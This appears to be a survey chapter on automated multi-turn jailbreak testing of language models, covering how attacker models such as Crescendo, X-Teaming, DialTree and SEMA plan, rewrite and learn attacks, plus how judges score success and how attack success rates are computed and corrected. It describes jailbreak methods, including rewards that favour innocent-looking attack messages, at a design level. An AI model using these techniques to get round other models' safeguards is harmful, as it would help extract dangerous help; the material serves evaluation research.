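Human testers are slow and expensive but can change their whole approach. Automated Crescendo failed on nine of 100 HarmBench tasks against GPT-4, and its inventors then succeeded at all nine by hand. But GPT-Red found more working attacks than human contestants did on the same set of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it better in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't cover.

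The simplest automated attacker is a language model with instructions. For Crescendo, GPT-4 received a description of the strategy, some examples, the target's latest reply, and a list of its own earlier questions with summaries of the answers. GPT-4 needed no further training for this, and testers can replace it with another model.

Shen and colleagues criticise such attackers for improvising, because two runs of the same attack can go in different directions and nobody can tell which part made an attack succeed. Their AMT-X divides the attack into phases, each with an objective, a turn limit and a rule for moving on. A fixed model rates how far the target refuses, cooperates or discloses information, and these ratings determine the next phase. Researchers can then remove a phase and measure the difference. Two runs can still differ, because the messages and replies can vary and lead to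 different phases.

X-Teaming divides the work among several models. A planner writes plans, each with a persona, a context and a sequence of steps. The attacker turns a plan into messages, and a verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5. The conversation moves on unless the score falls, in which case an optimiser rewrites the message up to four times, guided by written criticism from a model. If the plan ends before the conversation reaches its seven-turn limit, the planner extends the plan.

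In the standard set-up, each goal gets ten plans, with up to seven turns per plan and four rewrites per turn. If every rewrite goes to the target, one goal could take up to $10 \times 7 \times (1+4) = 350$ calls. A larger set-up, with 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites, could take 3,000. Most attacks stop far earlier, since successful conversations took about four turns, but the hardest goals use the most calls.

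A *tree search* tries several messages at the same point in a conversation and follows more than one of them. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, used one to train an attacker called DialTree. At each turn, the attacker writes four candidate messages, and the target answers each. Over five turns, the full tree would contain $4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}364$ messages, so the program cuts branches that are malformed or off topic, and drops others at random if too many remain. Guo and colleagues turned off the search for the final test, so each test conversation took at most five calls.

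DialTree learns by *reinforcement learning*, which means that training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. A conversation earns 1 if a separate safety model rates any reply as harmful enough, and 0 otherwise. The training method compares conversations about the same goal. If conversation $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its *advantage* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

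With four conversations and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the choices in the first conversation more likely and those in the other three less likely. If all four fail, their rewards are the same and provide no training signal.

A reward for harmful replies does not by itself teach an attacker to spend its early turns on preparation. Belaire and colleagues address this with two levels of learning. The upper level chooses a guide for each turn, such as a persona or a style, and the lower level writes the message. The upper level learns to maximise

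$$R(\text{reply}) - R(\text{message}) + \gamma V(\text{next state}),$$

where $R$ is a harm score, $V$ estimates what the rest of the conversation is worth, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to the future. A turn that gains nothing immediately can still score well if it makes a later success more likely. Subtracting the harm in the attacker's own message favours messages that look innocent.

The table compares what these attackers can do during a test.

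| Attacker | When it writes its messages | After a bad reply | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | After each reply | Deletes a refused exchange and rephrases | None |
| Reject, Remember, Retry | After each reply | Deletes the exchange and notes the reason | None |
| X-Teaming | After each reply, following a plan | Rewrites the message | None |
| DialTree | After each reply | Continues | Yes |
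| Two-level attacker | After each reply | Continues, with the full history visible to the target | Yes |
| SEMA | All before the conversation | Sends the next planned message | Yes |
| SEMA-Auto | After each reply | Continues until it judges that it has succeeded | Yes |

### When the attacker refuses

Most automated attackers are language models, and many have had safety training themselves. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. When it wrote Crescendo's messages, it refused only sometimes, so the refusal rate probably depends heavily on the instructions and the model version.

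Such a refusal can make the target look safer than it is if the lost turn is counted as one without a harmful reply, even though the target received no attack. Owiredu-Ashley trained a Llama model to write attacks more willingly, but in a pilot of 15 conversations it still refused three times, each time when the target was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He describes this as three of ten possible turns, but his averages imply that the Gemini conversations had 41 rounds in total, so the loss was closer to 7%. It may have made Gemini look slightly safer.

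Training the attacker and defender together can make the attacker refuse more often if both roles use the same underlying model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to write about 25% of its attacks, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role. Qwen models in the same set-up didn't do this. An attacker that refuses a quarter of the time would send only seven or eight messages in a ten-turn conversation. Refusals also interfere with training, because the attacker learns nothing from a conversation that never takes place. Feng and colleagues observed this when they built SEMA, so they first trained the attacker on examples of its own output in which it had not refused.

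### When the attacker loses its way

An attacker can also drift away from its original goal as the conversation continues, which Feng and colleagues call *intent drift*. A conversation that began with a request for help breaking into a computer might end with a discussion of the ethics of hacking, without the target having refused or done anything forbidden. Attackers that adapt to the target's replies are especially prone to this because a few polite deflections early on can steer the rest of the conversation.

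In Owiredu-Ashley's early trials with 30-turn conversations, the attacker model began to copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns and later thanked the target for its insights. He had trained the attacker on single messages, and he suspects that the helpful text building up in the conversation pulled it away from its task. A 30-turn test with an attacker that drifts this way may be hardly more demanding than a 15-turn one. For the main experiment, he cut the limit to ten turns and instructed the attacker not to imitate the target.

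SEMA's reward discourages drift by multiplying two things together:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Alignment} \times (\text{Risk} + \text{Detail}).$$

All three scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 0.9 for both risk and detail gets 0.9 overall if its alignment with the goal is 1, but only 0.09 if its alignment is 0.1. DialTree instead cuts off-topic branches during training.

Reinforcement learning can damage an attacker in other ways. DialTree has to label its reasoning and its message so that the program can tell them apart. During training, the share of wrongly formatted outputs rose from almost none to over 70%. Guo and colleagues stopped the rise by no longer penalising the labels in failed conversations. Huang and colleagues' attacker began sending the same message every turn, and the target repeated its answer each time, so the researchers added a penalty for overlap between consecutive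 messages.

In early versions of SEMA-Auto, the attacker either stopped after a single message every time or always continued to the limit. This pattern appeared within the first one or two training updates and persisted even when Feng and colleagues added rewards for stopping at the right moment. An attacker that never stops produces no examples of stopping for a reward to reinforce. They fixed the problem by training the attacker on the correct decision after each reply, separately from the reward for successful attacks. Without such a fix, a supposedly multi-turn test could consist entirely of single messages.

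### When the attacker keeps finding the same weakness

A reward for success gives an attacker no reason to look for a second method once the first works. *EvoFlint* (2026) warns that selecting attacks by success rate alone produces "fifty variants of the same trick". This hardly matters if the aim is to show that a weakness exists, but if the aim is to find out how many there are, a success rate near 100% can conceal that the attacker has found just one. If the developer then fixes that weakness, a test with the same attacker may make the model look very safe even if others remain.

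This narrowing also affects training meant to make models safer. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that a defender that meets only similar attacks has fewer kinds of failure to learn from. In the experiments for *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender delayed the narrowing, but the advantage had disappeared by the 24th round of training, even though an improving defender might be expected to force the attacker to vary its methods.

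Using several defenders seems to help more. In OpenAI's early trials, attackers trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine defenders and replayed the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. Some of the replayed attacks failed, which shows that the attacker had adjusted to particular defenders instead of relying on one attack that beat them all.

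*CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards variety directly, giving its attacker separate rewards for varying its strategy and its content. Belaire and colleagues found that the guides in their two-level method also helped. EvoFlint keeps an archive of distinct failures, so a new attack can survive without beating the most successful one.

Varied plans don't always produce varied conversations. Rahman and colleagues measured how much X-Teaming's plans differed in meaning and found a diversity score of 0.70, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method. Zhang and colleagues later compared the messages that X-Teaming and Crescendo sent to a large Llama model in repeated runs on the same goals. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied, with an average similarity of 0.756 against Crescendo's 0.784. Over all turns, the average similarity was 0.784 for both methods, even though Crescendo has only one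 strategy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversations grow more alike as they approach the same forbidden request.

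## How judges decide that an attack succeeded

The shop's judge only has to search each reply for a discount code, but most forbidden behaviours produce no such string. Whether a reply gives real help with a burglary depends on how complete and specific it is, and two careful readers may disagree about this. Testers judge replies using people, keyword rules, language models or panels of models.

### Four kinds of judge

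Human judges are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use them to check the other kinds of judge. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators read each request together with the reply but scored only the reply. They judged whether it would materially help someone do harm, regardless of how polished it was. Cases with large disagreements went to a second round of human review.

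A keyword rule counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". It takes almost no compute and always produces the same result on the same text. But it wrongly counts replies that change the subject or contain only nonsense as successes, and it misses replies that apologise first and then help. In *TRAP* (2026), the keyword rule was more permissive than judges with a written rubric, which required a more complete answer.

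A judge model uses a rubric to grade the reply on a scale. Owiredu-Ashley's scale runs from 1 (a flat refusal) through 3 (general content that nobody could act on) to 5 (complete and directly usable). Researchers must also choose which scores count as a success. Owiredu-Ashley counts a 4, while *RedDarwin* (2026), which also uses a five-point scale, counts only a 5. He also warns that a judge with safety training may refuse to engage with harmful text or score it too low.

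Model judges also differ in what they receive. HarmBench's judge doesn't get the attacker's message, so it may find a reply meaningless if the message told the target to use code words. A judge that does get the message may react to a shocking request even when the reply was harmless. To avoid this problem, the human annotators had to score only the reply.

Panels combine several verdicts by majority, by median or by requiring everyone to agree.

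### One reply or the whole conversation

Suppose the shop's assistant says in its second reply that the staff code starts with STAFF. In its fourth reply it says that the month comes next, and in its sixth it declines to reveal the code but gives the last two digits. The shop's search finds no leak because no single reply contains the whole code, even though the customer now knows it.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a judge that scores only the latest reply, $e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$, from one that scores the conversation so far, $e_t = \mathcal{E}(H_t, x)$. They point out that a target may refuse the final request after giving useful information in earlier replies. Owiredu-Ashley's judges received only the goal and the current reply, so they could have missed information leaked earlier in the conversation.

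Scoring a whole conversation requires a rule for combining the replies. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers spoken dialogues, told its human raters to consider every turn, not only the last. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, uses a more precise rule. Its judge checks each reply against the information available at that point, so later evidence can't make an earlier reply unsafe, and unsafe guidance still counts even if a later reply corrects it.

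This rule is sensible for deciding whether the target was at fault, but less suitable for deciding whether the attacker got what they wanted, which is the criterion GAO used to judge its test. Judging a full transcript by that criterion also requires separating what the target contributed from what the attacker already knew and typed in.

Partial help is common in conversations, so a yes-or-no verdict depends heavily on how much help the judge requires to count an attack as successful. Shen and colleagues measured this effect using a panel of three models from different families. The Grader splits a reply into separate claims and fills in a checklist. The Critic challenges the Grader's verdicts, the Defender responds to the Critic, and the Grader revises the checklist. After two rounds, a majority vote decides each checklist item.

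Three items on the final checklist are critical: the harmful information must be complete and structured, it must contain real values instead of placeholders, and it must include steps or quantities that a person could follow. Passing one of these is enough for a score of 7 out of 10, which counts as a success under the lenient measure. The strict measure requires all three. In three runs of 42 attacks each, the lenient success rate was 97.6% to 100%, and the strict rate was 66.7% to 78.6%. In the run with the largest gap, a third of the attacks succeeded only by the lenient measure. Both rates come from the same verdicts on the same replies, so the gap reflects the two definitions of success and does not measure the panel's mistakes.

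### How a judge's mistakes change the success rate

Even when the definition of success is settled, the judge $J$ will sometimes mislabel an attack. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

Let $a$ be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share $a$ of all attempts, and the judge counts TPR of them. Failures make up the other $1-a$, and the judge wrongly counts FPR of those. The expected attack success rate is therefore

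$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different measured success rates. Attacks succeed half the time against both, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. On the first system the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second they are 0.90 and 0.30, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Its mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, which its overall accuracy would not reveal.

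False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. Of 10,000 attempts, the judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 failures. The reported success rate is 387 out of 10,000, or about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and only 23% of the flagged replies are harmful.

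The same judge would underestimate a high success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR} + (1-\mathrm{TPR})},$$

which is about 23% for this judge. Below that point it makes a target look weaker than it is, and above it, safer.

### Correcting the rate

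If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, which is the true rate.

The correction becomes unstable as the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) get closer together, because it divides by the difference between them. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, it divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured success rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true success rate.

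A good judge doesn't remove the difficulty when successful attacks are rare. Testers must estimate the error rates by comparing the judge with people on a *calibration set*, and those estimates are uncertain too. With $n$ test attempts, $m_0$ hand-labelled failures and $m_1$ hand-labelled successes, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

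In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts, with 100 hand-labelled replies of each kind, the standard error is about two percentage points, twice the true rate of 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false alarms, so running more attacks would hardly help. To reduce the standard error to half a point, people would have to label about 1,900 harmless replies. Reading the 387 flagged replies and discarding the false alarms would be much less work. This would leave 90 confirmed successes, or 0.9%, and miss only the ten that the judge overlooked.

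The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the calibration set and in the test. This assumption can fail when a judge is calibrated on one model and used on another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for the first model's answers but only 0.09 for the second's. Using a shared calibration to compare the models led to the wrong conclusion, with high confidence, about which was more accurate. The judges were marking answers as right or wrong rather than identifying harmful replies, but the arithmetic is the same. Because error rates can vary in this way, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each method of attack.

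### Tests against human labels

Judges of harmful replies make different mistakes on different targets. Song and colleagues scored their MultiBreak scripts with two judges, Llama Guard (a safety classifier from Meta) and a small GPT model. The table gives the success rates with one try per script.

| Target | Llama Guard | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 48% |
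| GPT-4.1-mini | 75% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 68% | 70% |

Llama Guard rates the small DeepSeek model the least safe of the five, while the GPT judge rates it the safest. Human labels support Llama Guard's rating. On a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies, a GPT judge agreed with the human labels only 13% of the time, and in every disagreement it had labelled a harmful reply safe. On GPT-4.1-mini's replies, agreement was 91%.

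Song and colleagues also report that Llama Guard's false positive rate was 60% on replies from the DeepSeek model and zero on those from GPT-4.1-mini. Both rates are rough because people rated few of the replies as harmless. The published figures are consistent with a sample of 149 replies per model, with nine false positives among 15 harmless replies from the DeepSeek model and none among 11 from GPT-4.1-mini. A gap that large would still rarely arise by chance.

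*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the least favorable results for model judges. It compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. HarmBench's judge, for example, had an accuracy of 45% on one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's.

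These figures don't mean that a judge's verdict on a typical reply is a coin flip. To save labour, people labelled only replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of what a well-defended model produces. The study therefore measured how well the four judges separate real successes from another judge's false alarms. But those false alarms were numerous, since people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

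Results from other recent checks on more ordinary samples range from poor to very good. In RedDarwin's check, two people each scored 100 replies and agreed with the judge on 95 and 96 of them. The judge marked 47 replies as successes, while the two people marked 42 and 45. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three possible judges on 279 attack conversations labelled by two doctoral students. It rated each judge by its *F1 score*, which is high only if the judge finds most real successes and most of the successes it flags are real. One open-weight model scored 86%, while GPT-4o-mini and another open-weight model scored 66% and 62%.

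*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) ran plain model judges on StrongREJECT's human-labelled replies, 21% of which were successful jailbreaks. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.58, depending on the model used, so a tester can't assume a model judge is reliable because someone else's was. Checking the judge on about a hundred replies from the actual test is enough to catch a bad judge, but not to measure a low false positive rate precisely.

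### What agreement between judges proves

Instead of human labels, Zhang and colleagues used other judges as a check. Each of the five attack methods they rebuilt had its own judge. They counted how often each method succeeded according to that judge, then how often all three judges in the study agreed that it had. These are the results on GPT-4o, over 159 HarmBench goals:

| Method | Its own judge | All three judges |
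|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

Foot-in-the-Door, which works up from harmless questions, has a success rate 13 points higher than Crescendo's when each method is scored by its own judge, but 47 points lower when all three judges must agree. Foot-in-the-Door's judge labels replies only as safe or unsafe, and Chain of Attack's also gives a yes or no. The other three methods share a judge that uses a five-point scale, and their rates fell much less when all three judges had to agree. In a separate comparison, Chain of Attack's judge found less than half as many successes in Foot-in-the-Door's conversations as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed for a particular attack may be overfitted to it.

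The stricter figures aren't the true rates either, because no person labelled these replies. Requiring all three judges to agree removes false alarms but also misses some real successes. If each judge recognised 90% of real successes and the judges erred independently, all three would agree on 73% of them (0.9³). These misses alone can hardly explain Foot-in-the-Door's fall, since Crescendo lost only nine points under the same rule.

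Owiredu-Ashley's panel agreed more closely, but the evidence for this is far more limited. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply independently, and the median score counted. The panel found four jailbreaks in 15 conversations, and all three judges scored each one at least 4. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the success rate. Four unanimous verdicts out of four are weak evidence of reliability because, as with GAO's four successes, they suggest only that the long-run rate of unanimity is above about 47%. The same three models were the targets, so in every conversation one judge was scoring its own model's replies. About 112 verdicts per judge were too few for Owiredu-Ashley to tell whether this made a difference.

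He credits the median with preventing several wrong verdicts by individual judges, but without human labels, nobody knows whether the outlying judge was wrong. A panel can average out its judges' independent mistakes, but not the ones they share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some forbidden behaviours, its judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. When all the other judges got a reply wrong, the remaining one usually did too.

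### When the judge also guides the attacker

In many adaptive tests, the judge that decides the result also gives the attacker feedback after each turn. Suppose a target never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. A test that scores a single reply would report a success rate of about 3%. If the attacker instead gets a verdict on each of up to 20 replies and stops at the first one flagged, the test would report a success rate of 46% ($1 - 0.97^{20}$), assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

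In this example the attacker benefits from the judge's mistakes by luck. An attacker that uses the judge's scores to choose or improve its messages can also learn to cause those mistakes, because it gets the same reward for a reply that fools the judge as for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a large effect even without deliberate learning. It tested a Best-of-N attack, which tried up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. Against one small model, this attack had the highest success rate of the attacks compared. It ranked lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful.

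AMT-X has the same weakness, because the panel's scores determine which techniques the attacker drops and when it moves to the next phase. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the reported rates as an upper bound on what an attacker who sees only the target's replies would achieve. In a pilot with 34 hand-labelled replies, the panel missed one of the 20 harmful replies and wrongly flagged five of the 14 harmless ones (about 36%). With those error rates, the correction formula turns a lenient success rate of 97.6% into 104%, which is impossible. The pilot is too small to correct the result, and it did not measure how often the panel errs on replies that an attacker has obtained with the panel's help.

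Hiding the scores from the attacker, as Owiredu-Ashley did, avoids the problem. A tester who wants to keep the feedback can use a different judge for the final result, but this helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. People can also check the reported successes, which are usually few enough to read. If they reject one, they still don't know whether the attack would have failed, because the false alarm ended the conversation early. To find out, the tester would have to resume the conversation and let the attacker use the rest of its budget.

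## What an attack success rate counts

Even with a perfect judge, two testers can attack the same chatbot on the same goals and report very different success rates, because they count different things. The shop's list of 40 messages had a success rate of 5% per message and 100% per goal. Published rates differ in the same way, and readers can rarely tell from the figure alone which kind it is.

### What the rate estimates

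Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates with survival rates in medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment are alive after three years. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat the percentages as estimates of two probabilities in the wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the *estimand*. If the trial had measured survival after two years on the new drug and after three on the standard one, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

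An attack success rate (ASR) estimates a probability that depends on the threat model and on a rule for combining several tries at the same goal. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can show which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR measures its own probability well. A larger sample guarantees neither condition, just as adding patients to a study of two-year survival would not make it measure three-year survival.

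Kaur similarly points out that harm rates can change with the scoring rule or the sampling even when the model stays the same. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) focuses on the scoring rule and examines how papers' different criteria for harmfulness affect their results.

Bad prompts and inaccurate judges damage validity. Coherence often fails because of the rule for combining attempts, which is easier to overlook. Papers usually report the share of goals reached, but a goal may have had one attempt or several hundred. An ASR is *one-shot* if each goal gets a single scored attempt, and *best-of-N* if a goal counts as reached when any of $N$ attempts succeeds.

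Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for ten attempts, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392, even though the target is equally weak in each case.

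### One response against 392

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison published in 2023 by Yangsibo Huang and four co-authors. They introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack by AdvBench's makers that uses access to the model's internals to search for text to add to the request. Against the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG 31%. The researchers concluded that Generation Exploitation was the more effective attack.

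Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each figure was produced. GCG adjusted its added text for 500 steps per request, and the target then gave one response, which the judge scored. Generation Exploitation drew eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, or $49 \times 8 = 392$ responses per request. A scoring model selected the most harmful-looking response, and the judge scored only that one.

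Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 tries succeeds, while GCG's 31% is the rate for a single try. If a plain request has even a 1% chance of getting a harmful response on each try, 392 tries will almost certainly produce one, so comparing the two rates can't show which attack is better. A closer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 texts from its 500 steps had worked.

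Chouldechova and colleagues also reran Generation Exploitation on the same model. At most settings, a single response to a plain request succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG. The ranking might therefore have reversed if each attack had been allowed one response, although the two figures come from different experiments.

Both rates are legitimate. The one-shot rate applies to a person who asks once and gives up, while the best-of-392 rate applies to someone who has a script, control over the model's settings and a way to find the one useful reply among hundreds. In the experiment, the scoring model found the useful reply. A person without one would have to read the replies and might not recognise a correct answer.

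Papers can use the same label for different success rates. In Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, "Top-1" counts a goal as a success if any variant of the attack achieves it. In the paper on the GPTFuzzer attack, "Top-1" is the success rate of the single best template, applied to every goal. An attack with ten templates that each work on a different tenth of the goals would score 100% under Chu's definition and 10% under GPTFuzzer's. Picking the best template on the same goals used for the final score inflates the result, because some of that template's lead may be luck. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

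### Resending the plain request

An attack that gets 50 tries should beat the plain request sent 50 times, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the repeated sampling baseline, as well as the plain request sent once.

Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on 160 prompts, with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as the target. Each jailbreak had about 50 tries per prompt. The best reached a success rate of 88%, while most stayed below 60%. Chu and colleagues also sent each plain prompt once, without a jailbreak, and reported a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain prompts 50 times each, they got 83%, which is close to the best jailbreak's rate and higher than most of the others.

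The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the 160 prompts contain no forbidden request. The *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, was 2.0, far above usual values. Replies at that temperature can be incoherent, and each of the 50 replies adds another chance of a false positive from the judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models comply when someone repeats a request, but it does show how misleading a comparison with a one-shot baseline can be.

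In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the same older model at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They sent it 50 AdvBench requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was zero according to all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to a keyword rule, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with a rubric. An informal reading of the replies suggested about 42%.

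The rise from zero to somewhere near half is too large for the keyword rule to explain. It is also compatible with a very low chance of success per response. If each response had a 0.7% chance of success for all 50 requests, the best-of-100 rate would be about 50%, and a test with one response per request would most likely find no successes.

### Equal averages, different risks

We need more than the average chance of success to calculate what happens over many attempts. The table shows three imaginary targets, each with a one-shot ASR of 20%.

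| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Best of 5 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every goal | 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.39 for half the goals, 0.01 for the other half | 20% | 48% | 70% |
| 1 for a fifth of the goals, 0 for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If each attempt at any goal has a 0.2 chance of success, a patient attacker will reach practically all of the goals. If attacks always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, repeated attempts don't help. A test that tries each goal only once can't distinguish these two targets, even with millions of goals. The tester has to try the same goals repeatedly.

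In the Generation Exploitation rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature hardly changed the one-shot rate on the 13-billion-parameter model until the highest settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed. The chance of success fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to a little above it for others, and these shifts roughly cancelled out in the average. Over 49 attempts, however, a request with a small chance of success each time is much more likely to succeed at least once than a request with practically none, so the model was more exposed to a persistent attacker.

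The spread also determines the shape of the curve at very large $N$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially. But on most of the models, the average success rate approached 100% much more slowly, following a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the remaining gap by about the same factor. The average rose slowly because a small group of requests had a tiny chance of success and still had no successful attempt long after the others did. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since every request succeeded within the budget, and its average rose faster than a power law.

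### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Running thousands of attempts on every goal is expensive, so testers would like to predict the best-of-1,000 rate from perhaps 100 attempts per goal. No prediction is necessary up to the number of attempts they have made. If $s$ of $b$ independent attempts at a goal succeeded, an unbiased estimate of the best-of-$k$ rate for that goal is

$$1-\binom{b-s}{k}\bigg/\binom{b}{k}.$$

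This is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $b$ include at least one success. With two successes in ten attempts, the best-of-five estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%. The formula needs at least $k$ attempts per goal, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

One way to estimate success rates for more attempts than were run is to put each goal's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$. This usually gives too low a figure because some goals have had no successes. A goal with a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. Its observed rate is then zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, even though 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Another way is to fit a straight line to the early part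 of the curve on logarithmic scales and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicted success rates above 100%.

A better approach estimates the whole spread of chances across goals. The *beta-binomial* model assumes that each goal's chance $p$ comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Given $p$, the attempts at a goal are independent. The expected share of goals that survive $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over the distribution:

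$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which makes the total probability equal 1. Therefore

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

With one attempt, the expected success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, the average chance of success. For large $N$, the share of goals on which every attempt has failed is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many goals have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts raise the success rate slowly.

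Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The main version of SABER then starts from the measured best-of-$n$ rate and extends it:

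$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

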